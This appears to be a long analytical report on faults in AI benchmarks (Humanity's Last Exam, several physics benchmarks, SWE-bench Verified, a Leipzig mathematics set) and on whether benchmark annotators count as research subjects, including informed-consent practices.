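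The two models stay in the right order because they match the wrong answers equally often. The weaker one would overtake the stronger only if it matched more than 45% of them while the stronger one still matched 5%. That is unlikely to happen by chance, but it can happen if the weaker model was trained on the answers or if annotators copied its labels. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the revisions raised all seven models' scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points and left their order unchanged, apart from one broken tie. Errors in *Humanity's Last Exam* seem to have distorted impressions of how capable models are more than comparisons between them. The corrections to the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, by contrast, changed the ranking considerably.

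### The physics audit

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, investigated why models scored badly on physics benchmarks even though physicists who used the models found them strong. Most of the team are at Yale, and some work for Jump Trading, a trading firm that helped to fund the project. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and it never gave the accepted answer to 98 of them. Physics doctoral students attributed 86 of these failures to the benchmark, 8 to the model and 4 to the grading software, which had rejected correct answers.

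In one of the faulty questions, the reference solution's algebra was correct until the last line, which gave $-\sqrt{2}$ instead of $2-\sqrt{2}$. The question asked for a ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$. Such a ratio cannot be negative, so a reviewer could have noticed the error within the five minutes allowed.

The team did similar work on five other benchmarks. The scores in the table are GPT-5.6-Sol's averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

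| Benchmark | Source of the questions | What the auditors examined | Faulty questions | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Experts | 98 failures among 202 questions | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Experts | All 50 questions | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | Experts | 56 of 70 questions | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | Physics students | 56 failures among 100 questions | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
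| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises and exams | 74 failures among 100 questions | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | Existing exercises and exams | 22 failures among 100 questions | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch had the highest share of faulty questions, at least 43% in HLE-Physics, 60% in CMT-Benchmark and 38% of the audited part of CritPt, compared with 13% to 26% in the other three. This is the closest the audits come to a comparison between kinds of author, but it is unfair to the experts. Research-level questions are harder to state precisely, and exercises that teachers have set for years have had many readers who could complain about faults.

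Expertise may cause some of the faults. One CritPt question asked for an energy in a well-known model of magnetism but did not specify which of two standard conventions it used, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses the same convention may not notice the omission. The auditors of CMT-Benchmark repaired 29 of its 30 faulty questions, often by stating an assumption of this kind.

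The large gains on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics came mostly from correcting errors by the marking software, which had rejected 40 and 48 correct answers respectively. In one case, it rejected $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Marking also explains most of the change on CritPt. Its official answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own. Against these, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions before anyone repaired a question.

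The labels were less certain than the totals suggest. Two reviewers labelled 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics failures and agreed on 60. Most labels were "benchmark error", so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at most about 0.36 when chance was estimated from all the labels together. But the reviewers differed over whether the model was at fault in only 13 of the 24 disagreements. Even if a third reviewer had blamed the model in all 13, at least 77 of the 98 failures would still not have been blamed on the model.

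### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests in place of a reference answer. SWE-bench gives a model the description of a real problem in an open-source Python project, and the model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. These tests come from the project developers' own fix and may require details that the description doesn't mention.

OpenAI therefore hired people to screen the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test. The 93 software developers who took part were experienced in Python, had passed this test and received detailed feedback along the way. They had time to get to know the code, though they were not necessarily experts in the projects. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks on two faults, a vague description and tests that reject valid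 solutions. One serious rating was enough to discard a task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified.

This was good practice by the earlier sections' standards, with a test on realistic items, training, three independent judgements and a cautious rule for combining them. Nevertheless, in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team had checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 26 they checked for things that were not in the description. One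 task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the description.

Those 82 tasks are at least 16.4% of the benchmark, since the engineers did not audit the other 362. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left at most 2.7 points to measure. Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used one of its models to question others about the tasks, and every model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests needed but the description did not require. In the formula, seeing the answers raises $m$, especially for the models that have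 seen the most.

The developers had done fairly well. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks they discarded were faulty, as were 16.4% of the 539 they passed, they caught about 93% of the faulty tasks. OpenAI admitted that the filter was probably too strict, so the true figure is likely lower. But so many of the original tasks were faulty that even reviewers who missed only one faulty task in fourteen would have let through enough to make up a sixth of the final set.

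Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was less critical of SWE-bench Verified and called its error rate relatively low. That is fair compared with the original SWE-bench, but it doesn't help someone comparing two models that score 80%. OpenAI suggested replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks also come from the history of code repositories. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too, and Ansari and colleagues cite that audit among those that found further defects.

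### How the audits could mislead

Two of the audits looked only at questions that a model had failed. The finding that 88% of the examined HLE-Physics failures came from the benchmark therefore doesn't cover the 104 questions that the model answered acceptably, some of which may have wrong reference answers that the model happened to share. Auditing only failures also strongly affects the corrected score. On average, the model answered about 95 of the 202 questions correctly per attempt. Assuming that it rarely got credit for the 86 faulty questions, dropping them raises its score to about 82% without any new correct answers. The reported score is similar, at 78.7%. Excluding faulty questions is legitimate, but the gain is only as reliable as the auditors' judgment of which questions are faulty. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence because its auditors examined all 50 questions and kept 49.

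The material reviewers saw may also have influenced them. The students who reviewed HLE-Physics saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI, and a fluent argument that the benchmark is wrong can be persuasive. Ansari and colleagues were more careful with CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where they asked reviewers to sketch their own approach before reading the reference solution. But only one reviewer checked each of those questions, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results. Zhai and colleagues also let models propose repairs, with experts making the final decision. If an expert approves a model's answer without checking it properly, the corrected benchmark has the same defect as one whose annotators copied their labels from a model, and the model's score rises because the answer key now matches its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

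The auditors' employers also have interests, since Alibaba and OpenAI sell models and can gain when low scores turn out to be the benchmark's fault. The results for *Humanity's Last Exam* show little sign of favouritism. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models did. The Decoder noted that a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make rivals look better, especially makers of open models, which gives OpenAI a possible reason to want SWE-bench Verified retired. Phan and colleagues, who organised *Humanity's Last Exam*, have the opposite interest because they were auditing their own work. They still report 15.4%, and outsiders report more, so it is hard to dismiss the errors as an invention of model developers.

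None of this evidence shows that recruitment caused the errors. To test that, researchers would need to compare expert and non-expert writers working on the same subjects under the same rules.

### Filters, review time and single authors

The rules that contributors worked under could account for many of the errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*. As noted earlier, its difficulty filter let through questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that contributors were careful and only 3% of the questions they tried had a wrong answer. Nearly all of those would pass the filter, compared with about 19% of all attempts (13,000 of 70,000), so they would make up about 16% (3/19) of the questions that passed. That is close to the organisers' own estimate. If 5% were wrong at the start, the share would be 27%. These figures are only an illustration, because the attempts include repeated tries at the same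 question and reviewers later removed some errors.

If wrong answers got in this way, the affected questions should be easier than the rest once corrected, because they passed the filter on account of their wrong answers rather than their difficulty. Zhai and colleagues' scores fit this. After revision, GPT-5.2 was right on 52% of the changed questions, while its overall scores imply about 40% on the others. For xAI's Grok 4.1 the figures were 43% and about 24%. All seven models did better on the changed questions, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro was only about one percentage point better. Other explanations are possible. Models helped to draft the repairs, which may have pulled the new answers towards what models say, and the unchanged questions include the unresolved ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers.

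Prizes add to the effect of the filter. A contributor whose answer is subtly wrong sees every model fail and has little reason to recheck the answer, because they need the models to fail to qualify.

Review time was short, partly because of how the organisers divided it. If each of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers had two four-minute reviews, that came to about 1,700 hours, enough to spend 40 minutes on each of the 2,500 questions in the public set. Someone had to look at all 13,000 to choose that set, but reviewing every question briefly and then spending 40 minutes on each chosen one would have taken only about twice as long. More review helps only up to a point, as shown by SWE-bench Verified, where three trained people looked at every task.

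Having a single author per item is probably the easiest cause of error to fix. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same person usually supplied the question, the answer and the explanation, so one mistake could affect all three. Someone who solves the question without seeing the answer is much more likely to notice that the answer doesn't fit the question than a reviewer who reads the explanation, who tends to follow its steps. The CritPt auditors had to work this way because the official answers were not available.

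### Contributors who read one another's questions

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers in the spring of 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute. The contributors were not paid for their questions, though the institute covered travel and accommodation for outside participants. A question could go forward if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly, a much looser filter than the one for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Contributors then had to write out full solutions, which in several cases exposed a mistake in the original answer.

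Every contributor could read all the questions and see how the models had answered them. The discussions that followed led to corrections of errors, some of them major. Many contributors also changed a question, and sometimes its answer, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had already passed the filter.

These readers still missed some errors. After the workshop, an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical errors. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and three others were removed. During later testing, the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Stump and colleagues compare this with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, where an AI-assisted review led to 42% of 350 problems being changed or removed.

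The Leipzig set probably has few remaining errors. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the reference answer to 91 of the 100 questions in a single attempt. The guidelines asked for answers that were hard to guess, so a model would seldom match a wrong one by accident. At most about nine answers can therefore be wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the contributors. This bound is slightly less certain because the authors changed three answers to agree with a model.

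Peer reading does not fully explain this. The Leipzig contributors worked in one discipline, many of them in the same building, and were offered no prizes. The looser filter may matter more than any of these. If 3% of the drafts had wrong answers and 80% of all drafts passed, wrong answers would make up less than 4% of the questions that went forward, before any peer reading.

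## Whether annotators are research participants or workers

A person who labels benchmark items for a university may be a participant in its research, a worker it has hired, or both. In the United States, participants have two protections that ordinary workers lack. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), may have to review the study before it starts, and the researchers may have to obtain informed consent as federal rules require. Workers rely on their contract, labour law and the platform's terms. Many researchers ask workers for consent too, although the research rules don't require it, so when a benchmark paper reports that annotators gave consent, the researchers may have been meeting a legal requirement or following good practice.

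### The Belmont principles and the Common Rule

The American rules grew out of abuses in medical research. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, researchers recruited 399 poor African-American men with latent syphilis by promising them free health care. They then left the men untreated, even after an effective treatment became available, so that they could watch the disease progress. The outcry led to a national commission, whose Belmont Report of the late 1970s set out three principles:

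- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to do so.
- Beneficence means weighing whether the benefits of the research justify its risks.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

If low-paid workers in one country label violent posts to improve products used mostly in another, the project raises questions of both beneficence and justice.

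The Common Rule put these principles into federal regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), 15 other departments and agencies adopted the core of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rules in 1991. The text hardly changed until a major revision in 2017. The rule applies to research on people that a participating federal department conducts, funds or regulates, including research abroad. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues note in *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) that virtually all American universities also apply it to their other research on people.

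Two definitions determine whether the rule covers annotators. In HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Most academic benchmarks meet this definition, since their developers want to learn how well models perform in general. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher does one of two things:

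1. obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it; or
2. obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person.

Communication counts as interaction, so posting a task on a crowdsourcing platform and receiving the answers is enough. The researcher also clearly uses the answers. It is harder to decide whether the answers are about the annotator. A librarian who tells a researcher when the library closes is giving information about the library, but one who says whether they enjoy the job is giving information about themselves. An annotator's label can resemble either answer.

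### The argument that many annotators are human subjects

Shmueli and colleagues think that crowdworkers often count as human subjects, for these reasons:

1. Annotation for an academic project is research, because its purpose is to produce general knowledge.
2. Researchers interact with workers when they post a task, and they use what the workers send back.
3. What workers send back often reveals something about them. Emotion labels may reveal a worker's mood, and hate-speech labels may reveal political views. Mechanical Turk also tells requesters how long each worker took.
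4. Worker IDs identify people. Mechanical Turk gives each worker a permanent 14-character code that is linked to their name, email address and bank account.
5. Researchers therefore often need to submit their projects to an ethics board, even if they expect an exemption, because they cannot exempt themselves.

The claim that labels reveal something about workers is persuasive for judgements but weak for facts. Shmueli and colleagues quote similar guidance from the University of Washington, under which questions about what people think or how they do something usually produce information about them, while questions about unrelated facts do not. But information can reveal something about a person without being about that person. For example, an accountant's ledger may show that the accountant is careless, even though the ledger is about the company.

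The claim about worker IDs has wide consequences because Mechanical Turk supplied the workers for 80% of the crowdsourced tasks that Shmueli and colleagues surveyed. Lease and colleagues found in 2013 that Amazon used the same ID for a worker's account on its other sites, so a web search could lead to the worker's product reviews and from there to a name. However, universities hold their research assistants' bank details, and nobody calls the assistants human subjects for that reason. It seems more reasonable to ask whether researchers hold the ID for payment or use it in the research. Shmueli and colleagues recommend storing replacement codes that nobody can trace back to the IDs.

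### The argument that most annotators are part of the team

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, conclude that most people who label datasets are not human subjects. Their argument also has five steps:

1. A person is a human subject only if the information that researchers analyse to produce general knowledge is about that person. Information that merely comes from the person is not enough.
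2. The category an activity belongs to should depend on the activity, not on who performs it.
3. Researchers often do the same annotation themselves. For example, one team paid crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another did its own highlighting.
4. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. They are building a tool for research.
5. Crowdworkers who do the same labelling are therefore extra hands for the research team.

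Kaushik and colleagues add that it would be absurd to treat everyone who supplies information that a project uses as a human subject, because that would include every laboratory technician who reports a reading to a colleague.

The comparison with researchers works well for items that have one correct answer. It is weaker when a benchmark records how a population responds, because one author's responses cannot represent the population's. An author who rated how offensive some jokes were and then analysed the ratings would be doing something close to a self-experiment. By the same reasoning, a crowdworker who rated them would also be a human subject.

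Kaushik and colleagues accept that some crowdworkers clearly are research subjects. In one of their examples, researchers asked each worker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, recorded the workers' age and gender, and analysed how lying varied with both. Kaushik and colleagues also describe Shmueli and colleagues as suggesting that all crowdwork in machine learning is research on human subjects, which overstates that paper's position. Shmueli and colleagues call some cases a grey area and warn that treating every crowdworker as a subject might put university researchers at a disadvantage.

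The main disagreement is over what makes information "about" someone. For Kaushik and colleagues, it depends mainly on what the researchers analyse. For Shmueli and colleagues, it also matters what the data could reveal, whether or not anyone looks. Ethics boards' guidance differs too. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's guidance covers any project that interacts with participants through interviews, assessments, surveys or observations and publishes the data. The same annotation project could therefore need review at one institution but not the other.

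### Four kinds of annotation

Part-of-speech tagging, in which annotators mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on, is the easiest case to classify. The tags describe the words rather than the annotators, and linguists often do the tagging themselves. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low, but would still want an initial review if the researchers kept the worker IDs. Kaushik and colleagues use tagging as an example of work whose annotators are not research subjects.

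Taggers can become research subjects without doing anything different. If the researchers go on to report that people slow down over ambiguous words, they are studying how people process language, and the taggers are their subjects. Agreement statistics are a less clear case, because kappa describes how consistently particular people label. But developers usually compute kappa to judge the labels, much as a laboratory compares two technicians' readings to check an instrument, so computing it probably doesn't make the annotators subjects.

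Whether people who label hate speech are research participants or workers depends on what they are asked to do. If they apply a platform's written rule to posts, an author could do the same job, but a dataset of their own reactions describes them as well as the posts. If the developers also record the annotators' politics to compare groups, the annotators are research participants on either view.

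Whether annotators count as research subjects is a poor guide to how much the work might harm them. An ethics board may not review the work of someone who checks thousands of hateful posts against a rule, but may review that of someone who rates twenty mild jokes. Shmueli and colleagues see this as a gap in the rule on who counts as a subject. Kaushik and colleagues agree that workers who are not subjects can face risks, but want labour law and workplace safety rules to deal with those risks.

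People who grade chatbot answers can be either workers or research subjects. A grader who checks an answer against a rubric is doing the researchers' work for them. A grader who picks the answer they like better supplies a preference, from which the researchers may conclude that users in general prefer one model. That is a generalisation about people, so these graders look more like subjects. Kaushik and colleagues don't discuss preference grading directly, but they describe a project in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers also sorted the types of offensive language that people used, and somebody could use such data to work out which workers used each kind of insult most.

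People who take a timed test to set a human baseline are human subjects on both views. When biologists attempt an *ABC-Bench* task, their scores measure how well they perform, and the developers use the scores to draw conclusions about experts in general. Kaushik and colleagues' clearest examples of human subjects are similar, since researchers in those studies measure how workers perform. The scores are still about the biologists even if the paper is about the models and uses the human score only as a yardstick. In the same way, blood pressure readings taken in a drug trial from patients who don't get the drug are still about those patients.

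A study whose test-takers count as human subjects doesn't necessarily need a full review. The Common Rule exempts several kinds of low-risk study from most of its requirements. One exemption covers brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to in advance, if the researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, or if disclosure couldn't reasonably damage anyone's finances, job prospects or reputation. Another covers tests, surveys and interviews on similar terms. Disclosing a named specialist's poor score could damage their reputation, so developers of a baseline have a simpler case for exemption if they record scores without names.

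### Splitting collection from analysis

Kaushik and colleagues describe a loophole that lets researchers avoid ethics review without changing anything they do to annotators. Suppose one team hires annotators, builds a dataset and releases it with an anonymous code for each annotator. The team analyses only the labels, so on the narrow reading it has no human subjects. Another team downloads the dataset and studies the annotators. It has never interacted with them and cannot identify them, so it has no human subjects either. If one team had done both, it would have needed ethics review.

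Researchers have already studied crowdworkers using data that other teams collected, though Kaushik and colleagues don't suggest that anyone meant to evade ethics review. Several teams released datasets of crowdsourced items with anonymous worker codes. In 2019, Geva, Goldberg and Berant used some of these datasets to show that models trained on one group of workers' items generalised poorly to items from other workers. They also trained models to recognise which worker had written an item. Geva and colleagues did nothing to the workers, and the anonymous codes protected the workers from exposure. But an ethics board would also have examined how the original teams treated them. Examining that treatment matters more when researchers ask people to write toxic comments than when they ask for reading questions.

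To close the loophole, Kaushik and colleagues would add "release" to the rule, so that it covers researchers who use, study, analyse or release the information they obtain. A team planning to publish a dataset from which others could learn about the annotators would then need approval before collecting it, even if the published version was anonymous. People who later used the public dataset would not need approval unless they tried to identify someone.

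If the word were added, a board would still have to interpret "about whom" to decide whether a list of labels with worker codes is about the workers. Kaushik and colleagues ask the government for clearer guidance on this. The change could also discourage developers from publishing every annotator's label, which lets others study why people disagree. Such a release would be more likely to need review than one with only the majority labels, which reveal almost nothing about individuals.

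A team that keeps its data private could still split a project into two studies. It would collect labels and personal details but analyse only the labels in the first study, then strip out the identities and analyse the rest in the second. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards should judge related studies together, as some ethicists recommend for drug trials. This would be hard in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after collecting the data.

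### How often researchers ask, and who decides

Shmueli and colleagues searched the 6,776 papers accepted by three leading natural language processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. They found 703 that used crowdworkers, some to make training data and others for evaluation. Of these, 122 (17%) mentioned payment and 14 (2%) mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. The share mentioning payment rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020, while the share mentioning review rose from zero to just under 3% (five of 180 papers).

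The 2% figure suggests that few teams thought ethics review worth mentioning, but it doesn't show how many broke the rules. Some may have had approval and not said so, and in Kaushik and colleagues' view many didn't need it. They also say that researchers in the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction commonly seek review before they collect data from annotators.

Part of the explanation may be what researchers learn as students. Shmueli and colleagues quote 2020 course slides from Carnegie Mellon University that told students paid labelling needs no approval because it is not an experiment with human subjects. The slides advised students to consider approval if they might want to discuss the results in a paper. Under the Common Rule, neither payment nor publication determines whether a study needs approval, since researchers routinely pay human subjects and the definition of research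 does not mention publication.

Some teams do ask an ethics board. Nangia and colleagues, who ran the randomised trial of ways to train question writers, confirmed with New York University's board that building language datasets with crowdworkers is exempt from its oversight, including experiments on methods of collecting data. Kaushik and colleagues consider studies like this trial to be clearly research on human subjects, because the researchers assign workers to different conditions and compare how they perform. The two positions conflict only if the board meant that such studies have no human subjects, rather than that they have human subjects but qualify for an exemption. Exempting a whole type of work also gives the board no chance to look at what a particular project asks people to read or write.

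In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST used Mechanical Turk workers to help build BRIDGE, a benchmark for search systems. Language models labelled most of the passages. For the 4,056 on which the models disagreed, workers judged whether the passage contained enough evidence to support a given answer. The researchers obtained consent and say that they collected no personal data. They did not seek ethics approval, on the grounds that the study posed minimal risk, that workers were anonymous, and that such work is "commonly considered exempt from review".

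The researchers' decision is easier to defend than their reason for it. Whether a passage supports an answer is close to a question of fact, and they had graduate-level specialists make the same judgments on a sample of 700 items. On Kaushik and colleagues' argument, the workers were therefore not human subjects. Exemption is only for studies that have human subjects, and even those must fit one of the rule's exempt categories. Low risk alone does not qualify them.

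Common opinion doesn't determine exemptions either, but American researchers have more latitude than the two critical papers suggest. Both state that only an ethics board can grant an exemption. According to HHS guidance, however, the regulations don't specify who decides or require anyone besides the researcher to be involved, although the decision has to be correct. The department's Office for Human Research Protections recommends against letting researchers decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it accepts that an institution might let a researcher complete a yes/no checklist, file it and start work immediately. It also recommends recording the exact category of exemption.

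This guidance cites section numbers from before the rule's 2018 revision. The revised rule adds a limited review by the ethics board for some exemptions, including some in which researchers record answers that identify people. Many universities are also stricter than the federal government. At the University of Virginia, for example, an experienced member of the ethics board's staff decides whether a study is exempt, and a researcher who skipped this step would break university policy even if the study qualified. Readers could check a claim of exemption more easily if papers included the exemption category and who approved the exemption.

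The Common Rule would apply to a team at KAIST only if an American federal agency conducted, funded or regulated the work. South Korea has its own law, the Bioethics and Safety Act, which also requires ethics review of research on people and allows exemptions for some low-risk studies. The American rule is therefore useful for comparison with Ban and colleagues' statement, but it doesn't show they broke any law.

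### Companies and other countries

The Common Rule covers only work that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates. A company that pays for a benchmark with its own money therefore normally has no duties under the rule, while one that uses a federal research grant may. The professionals who wrote tasks for OpenAI's GDPval would normally depend on their contracts and on labour and privacy law for protection, though OpenAI could set up its own ethics committee. Shmueli and colleagues write that the definition of research typically does not include research in industry, but the definition has no exception for companies.

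State law can close some of this gap. Maryland, for instance, requires all research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. When a university and a company work together, the university's policy may also apply to its researchers' part of the project, even if the company hires the annotators.

Europe has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. National laws on ethics review mostly concern medical research, and universities and funding bodies set many of the requirements for other research. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, must declare whether their project involves human participants and explain how they will handle the ethical issues. Some countries go further, including Sweden, which requires approval from a national authority for research that uses sensitive personal data, such as people's political opinions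 or ethnic origin. A Swedish university team that recorded its hate-speech annotators' politics for research would need this approval even if it regarded the annotators as workers. The GDPR also covers annotators' personal data whether they are participants or workers, so the distinction matters less in Europe than in the United States.

Many other countries modelled their regulations on the American ones. Shmueli and colleagues name India, Japan, Korea and Taiwan among the places where academics use the American rule as a working standard. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* repeats the American definition almost word for word, including "about whom". Researchers there face the same uncertainty about annotators, though a local board may resolve it differently.

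### Planned changes to the Common Rule

HHS may soon change the American rule. Its regulatory priorities for 2026 include a possible revision that would simplify the Common Rule and reduce the burden on researchers and ethics boards, for example through clearer terminology and wider exemptions. The priorities are part of a government-wide plan released on 3 July 2026 (LeadingAge, *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released*, 2026). In September, Gill reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) that the department also intended to redefine undue influence and had not yet published its proposed text. Gill, who writes a newsletter critical of the administration, expects weaker protection for vulnerable people. The department argues that it would direct protection towards high-risk research.

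Wider exemptions would probably make the dispute about annotators less important, since researchers could treat more annotators as human subjects without a full review. Clearer terminology could settle much of the dispute, but only if it covered the words "about whom". The 2018 definitions apply until a new text takes effect.

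## What annotators are told before they agree

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives after learning, and understanding, what matters to the decision. It has three parts:

- Disclosure means that the researcher gives the person the relevant facts.
- Understanding means that the person takes them in.
- Agreement means that the person says yes, or does something that both sides take as a yes.

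The Belmont Report adds that the agreement must be voluntary, which depends mostly on pay and on who is asking.

Any of the three parts, disclosure, understanding and agreement, can be missing. A worker who scrolls past a complete notice and clicks "I agree" has been given the facts and has agreed, but hasn't understood them. If the notice says only "label some texts", a worker may understand every word and still know almost nothing about the job. Agreement is the easiest part to prove, because a click leaves a record. Outsiders can judge disclosure if the researchers publish the notice. There is no record of whether workers understood it unless somebody tests them.

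### What an annotator has reason to ask

The Common Rule lists what researchers must tell human subjects before they consent, unless the study is exempt. The GDPR requires any organisation that collects personal data from people to give them a notice. The table compares both with six things that could change an annotator's decision to take part.

| What the annotator may want to know | Why it matters | Common Rule | GDPR |
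|---|---|---|---|
| The content, including anything disturbing | Some people will not read about suicide or look at violence | Required, as procedures and foreseeable risks or discomforts | Not covered |
| The number of items and the expected time | They determine the hourly rate | Expected duration required; number of items not mentioned | Not covered |
| Pay and grounds for rejection | A rejection costs money and lowers the approval rate | Pay not listed; where relevant, the reasons for which the researcher may end someone's participation | Not covered |
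| Who funds the work | The annotator may object to the sponsor | Not listed | Only if the funder receives personal data |
| How the researchers will use and release the labels | Others may build products with them or study the annotators | Purposes required, and sometimes whether other researchers may reuse the data | Purposes and recipients of personal data |
| What the researchers record | Worker IDs, timings and demographic details can identify people | How far identifying records stay confidential | Purposes, storage period and the person's rights |

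The Common Rule also requires researchers to provide the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, which could easily include the pay and the sponsor. In practice, forms often leave the sponsor out. In *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, Cummings, Zagrodney and Day (2015) wrote what they considered a standard consent form for a psychology study. It covered the researchers' identity, the purpose and procedures, risks and benefits, confidentiality, the right to withdraw and contact details, but not funding.

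For annotators who are workers rather than research subjects, the Common Rule's list is only a useful model.

### Consent by acceptance and consent by call

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how differently researchers obtain consent. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a set of 320 questions to test how well automatic metrics score systems that look up documents before answering. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid $7.50 an hour to judge, for example, whether a passage supported a statement. The instructions said that the labels were solely for research and that the team might publish them as part of a benchmark. Accepting the task counted as consent to these terms.

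For *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) made 646 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one that a language model had changed to make it wrong. They emailed people with biomedical training and hired three, at $50 an hour, to judge 120 of the pairs. Before the work began, each annotator joined a call in which the team explained the task, its purpose and the plan to use the annotations in a research publication. The annotators gave their consent during the call.

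Treating acceptance of a task as consent costs nothing per person and leaves a record of who agreed and when. But workers accept the job and the terms with the same click, so anyone who objects to publication has to give up the pay. Mechanical Turk lets people preview tasks, but someone who accepts before reading has formally consented to terms they haven't seen.

Choi and colleagues also seem to have told workers little about what they stood to lose. The team made 10% of each batch attention checks and accepted a worker's responses only if the worker passed them all. A worker could therefore lose the pay for a batch over one lapse, but the terms listed in the paper concern only research use and publication. The defence is that there was little else to disclose, because the work involved harmless texts and factual questions and the team collected no personal information.

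A call lets annotators ask questions and lets the researcher hear whether the explanation made sense, but a 20-minute call with each of EgoNormia's 90 annotators would have taken 30 hours. A call is also harder to check afterwards than written instructions. Kwok and colleagues reproduce their written instructions word for word but sum up the call in a sentence. Some people also find it harder to say no on a call than to close a web page.

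The three annotators also needed to know about more than the task. The paper uses their answers to estimate how well experts can spot the errors, and reports individual scores of 55.0, 54.2 and 57.5 on a scale where guessing gives about 50. It identifies them only by letters, but a specialist might still want to know in advance that the publication would describe them as barely better than chance. Telling them that the annotations would appear in a paper may or may not have made this clear. Kwok and colleagues did not seek ethics review, although people who set a human baseline normally count as research subjects.

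### Whether people read consent forms

Much of the case for consent by acceptance rests on the assumption that people read the terms. Cummings and colleagues tested this by accident while studying whether people would refuse to join a study that might make its data public, as benchmark developers often do with labels. They posted a link on Twitter to an unpaid online study of personality. Half the visitors got the standard form, and the rest got the same form with a passage saying their data might go into a public repository.

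None of the 278 full or partial participants clicked "do not consent", apparently because few had noticed the passage. Of those whose form contained it, 53% were unsure whether they had seen it, while 34% of those whose form lacked it said they had. After the researchers explained the policy and asked directly, 24% said it would make them less likely to join a study.

They repeated the experiment with 38 people and a timer on the consent form. On average, people spent 26 seconds on a form of 481 or 554 words, which would take about two minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The quickest took three seconds. At least one person took three and a half minutes, which raised the average, so most people probably took less than 26 seconds.

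The finding that nobody refused is less certain than the finding that few people read the form. Another 628 people opened the link in the main experiment but did not take part, and some of them may have read the form and left. The study was also short and harmless, so it was sensible to skim the form.

People also skim paper consent forms. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study by Baren and colleagues in a hospital emergency department, where a research assistant first explained a survey on partner violence aloud. Of the 1,312 people who agreed to take part, 53% read any of the two-page form, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. In a 1982 study of patients at American veterans' hospitals, 28% did not know that they were research subjects, although the hospitals had their signed forms on file.

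People with a stake in the subject may read more. *The Acceptability of Online Consent in a Self-Test Serosurvey* surveyed people who had worked on the West African Ebola outbreak, and 87% said they had read all or most of the online materials. That figure is self-reported, and nobody timed their reading. Some who had skipped parts still felt completely informed, so asking annotators whether they feel informed is a poor test of whether they are.

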